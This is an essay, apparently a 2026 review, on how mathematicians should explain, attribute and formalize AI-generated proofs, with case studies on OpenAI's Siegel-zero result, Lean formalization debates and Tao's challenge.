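Sophie Huiberts thinks that people who prove a theorem owe everyone else an explanation. They must at least explain what they did and mark which steps are new and which are well known. If an earlier author explained an important idea badly, the new paper should explain it better. Journals already enforce this duty by sending badly written papers back. An expert who gets a result by prompting an AI has the same duty.

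Huiberts thinks OpenAI's release fails on these points. It spread 372 results over 719 papers without proper attribution. It also kept others from presenting the results well. Some ChatGPT users had already found some of them and were writing them up properly.

David Bessis describes the same problem from experience in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He says he never wrote down the best theorem of his career. He had already left academia when he announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks the remark discouraged this, because nobody gets credit for proving what somebody else has already claimed.

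Withholding a correct theorem until somebody has explained it prevents others from building on it, and they may spend months on a problem that has already been solved. Experts worked quickly through some of OpenAI's results, but those results were on famous problems, where an explanation brings attention. The incentive that Bessis describes matters much more for the hundreds of lesser results.

### Why not formalize everything at once?

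If formal proofs now take little effort to produce, mathematicians could formalize the entire literature and leave the explanations for later. In September 2026, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford announced a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and invited people to imagine the next trillion lines. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) supports the project. In 2024, Buzzard had just won a five-year grant of about £934,000 for the human-led Fermat project, which aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Less than two years later, an AI system had formalized the whole proof. Asher wants to use this ability to build one library where people can search and check all of mathematics.

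Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues from the Lean community share the goal but worry about the rush to reach it. They argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. When a theorem was never in doubt, the benefit has to come from what people do with the code, such as generalizing the theorem or connecting it with another field.

Their main example is the sphere-packing project in eight dimensions. After Math, Inc.'s agent had finished the proof, the original team tried to clean up the code. They decided this wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded the code and redid the work, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard likewise praised Anthropic's Fermat formalization but doesn't intend to end his own, which follows a more modern proof.

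Avigad and colleagues conclude that a bad formalization is worse than none. It could use up millions of dollars, discourage people from doing the work well, and disrupt the habits that research depends on. They think a large failure could set the field back by decades.

*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, a review by Alonso (2026), lists ten requests for people who formalize mathematics. Among other things, they should rely on libraries that people manage, avoid duplicates, state theorems in general form, review additions in public and keep the code working with new versions of Lean. They should not accept bad code planning to fix it later.

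The list draws on *Mathlib's values*, by the Lean Community. Subject experts and Lean experts both review what goes into Mathlib, and the maintainers promise to keep it working indefinitely. Their slogan is that "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point", where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Mathlib's definition of "even" shows why general definitions are useful. The usual definition, *n* = 2*k*, needs a number 2 to multiply by, while Mathlib's, *n* = *r* + *r*, needs only addition, so it also makes sense for things like vectors. Mathlib can therefore prove once that the sum of two even elements is even, for every system where the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. An AI prover working on a problem about natural numbers can stop at a proof for those numbers, but the next project then has to prove the same fact again for the integers.

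Despite these demands, Avigad and colleagues think people could formalize most of mathematics within three years, and they propose a non-profit platform where mathematicians control the tools. They also want more resources for Tau Ceti, the AI-written library behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Other AIs review its code, which is in tension with the wish for human review.

The warning about definitions is well supported, but the prediction of lasting damage is more speculative. The sphere-packing team started again, so the bad version wasn't permanent, and Anthropic's team drastically shortened the Riemann proof in only days. But a shorter proof can still use definitions that are too narrow, and being able to rewrite a proof faster doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

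### Tao's challenge on Siegel zeros

Terence Tao has proposed using AI to help people understand results that AI has already proved. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) argued that there is too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems and described a future in which it supports mathematical understanding. Eleven days later, he posted an experiment of this kind on one of OpenAI's results.

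The result concerns relatives of the zeta function called *L*-functions. Each comes with a number *q*, the period of a repeating pattern of signs. A Siegel zero would be a zero β of such a function extremely close to 1, and for about a century nobody could rule these out. OpenAI's paper proved that there is a constant *c* > 0, the same for every *q*, such that

(1 − β) log *q* ≥ *c*

Tao connected this with a question from Gauss. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This fails if one adds √−5 to the number system, because 6 is then both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss knew nine values of *d* for which unique factorization holds when one adds √−*d*: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one more, but their method put no limit on its size. Kurt Heegner showed in 1952 that there is no tenth value.

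A very large tenth value would give a pattern of period *d* a zero with 1 − β roughly equal to 1/√*d*. OpenAI's inequality then requires (log *d*)/√*d* to be at least about *c*. This expression shrinks towards zero as *d* grows, so *d* cannot be too large, and working out *c* would also give a limit on *d*. The best limit Tao mentions from older methods of this kind is *e*⁵⁵, or about 8 · 10²³.

In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) asked people to use AI to calculate the limit from each version of the new proofs, without using Heegner's method. These calculations are tedious for a person but well suited to AI. Comparing the limits would show which version is strongest. If one limit were low enough for a computer to check every case below it, the result would also be a new solution to Gauss's problem, perhaps one clean enough to include in Mathlib.

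Nobody seems to have published a list of entries, but Kimura's paper from the same month, *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), does much of what Tao wanted. Kimura calculates that *c* can be 0.00058. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and it is 1 when factorization is unique. Kimura proves that *d* is below 1.61 · 10¹⁵ whenever the class number is at most 2000. This bound covers Tao's hypothetical tenth case and is almost 500 million times smaller than *e*⁵⁵.

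Kimura handled the remaining cases with an existing sieve and existing tables, and obtained a complete list of 16,453,493 number systems. Earlier lists that did not assume an unproved hypothesis stopped at class number 100. The Lean proofs of Kimura's two bounds reuse code from an earlier formalization of OpenAI's argument.

Other mathematicians rewrote the proof itself. William Banks of the University of Missouri wrote an exposition, *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (2026), and shared a draft with Bryce Kerr. Kerr used that draft and help from ChatGPT to find a conceptually simpler argument, presented in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026). *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cites both, as well as further versions by Green and van Dijk and a sketch by Tao. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective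 Brauer-Siegel* (2026) extends the subject to other number systems and cites several of the rewritten proofs.

Tao had posted his sketch the day before the challenge, so the challenge did not start this work. Calculating a limit is also a weak test of understanding, because an AI can do it for somebody who has not followed the proof. Kerr's simplification is better evidence that people understood the argument. That understanding was also useful, because Alpöge recognized OpenAI's argument as a version of Stepanov's method, which the Riemann proof builds on. That proof also covers these *L*-functions and rules out Siegel zeros altogether, so it soon superseded the theorem, but the short proofs are still worth reading for their method.

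### Who should write the readable account?

An AI can write a first draft of an explanation immediately, and Kerr's paper shows that it can be useful to an expert who knows what to ask for. Without that guidance, the AI needs a clearer standard for a good explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to define "motivated explanation" more firmly and to give good explanations the academic credit that new proofs have had. A definition would also give AI developers something to train and test for. Until one exists, an AI draft needs a reader who can point out where the argument becomes hard to follow, and someone to check its citations.

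The person who steered the AI can often say which ideas mattered, as Alpöge can for the Riemann proof. Under Huiberts's rule, that person is responsible for explaining the proof, which is a good default if they contributed to the mathematics. Most of the formalizers whom Collins and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep control of the strategy, which would also leave them better able to explain it. But someone who typed a single prompt may understand the proof no better than any other reader. OpenAI's release lists only the company as author, which Friedman criticizes, so readers don't know whom to ask. Whoever writes the explanation needs time, and often help from specialists in fields they don't know.

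Some of the best explanations of AI-written proofs have so far come from later readers. OpenAI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, relying partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they and other number theorists worked through the proof and found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way but introduced no new concepts. People who had developed those ideas were well placed to recognize them. Such people are harder to find when an AI-written paper has incomplete citations.

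Later readers also need a reason to do the work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's papers and ask for volunteers to review the changes. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to treat interpreting AI-generated results as a central part of their job. They propose that universities rely less on lists of papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and mentoring, where candidates can show their understanding.

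For a famous theorem, it is probably enough for the person who steered the AI to promptly publish the main ideas, the sources and a list of what they don't understand. Specialists will want to write the rest of the explanation. For a minor result, nobody else may volunteer to explain it, so whoever releases it should provide a readable account from the start, with an AI doing most of the drafting and a named person taking responsibility for it.
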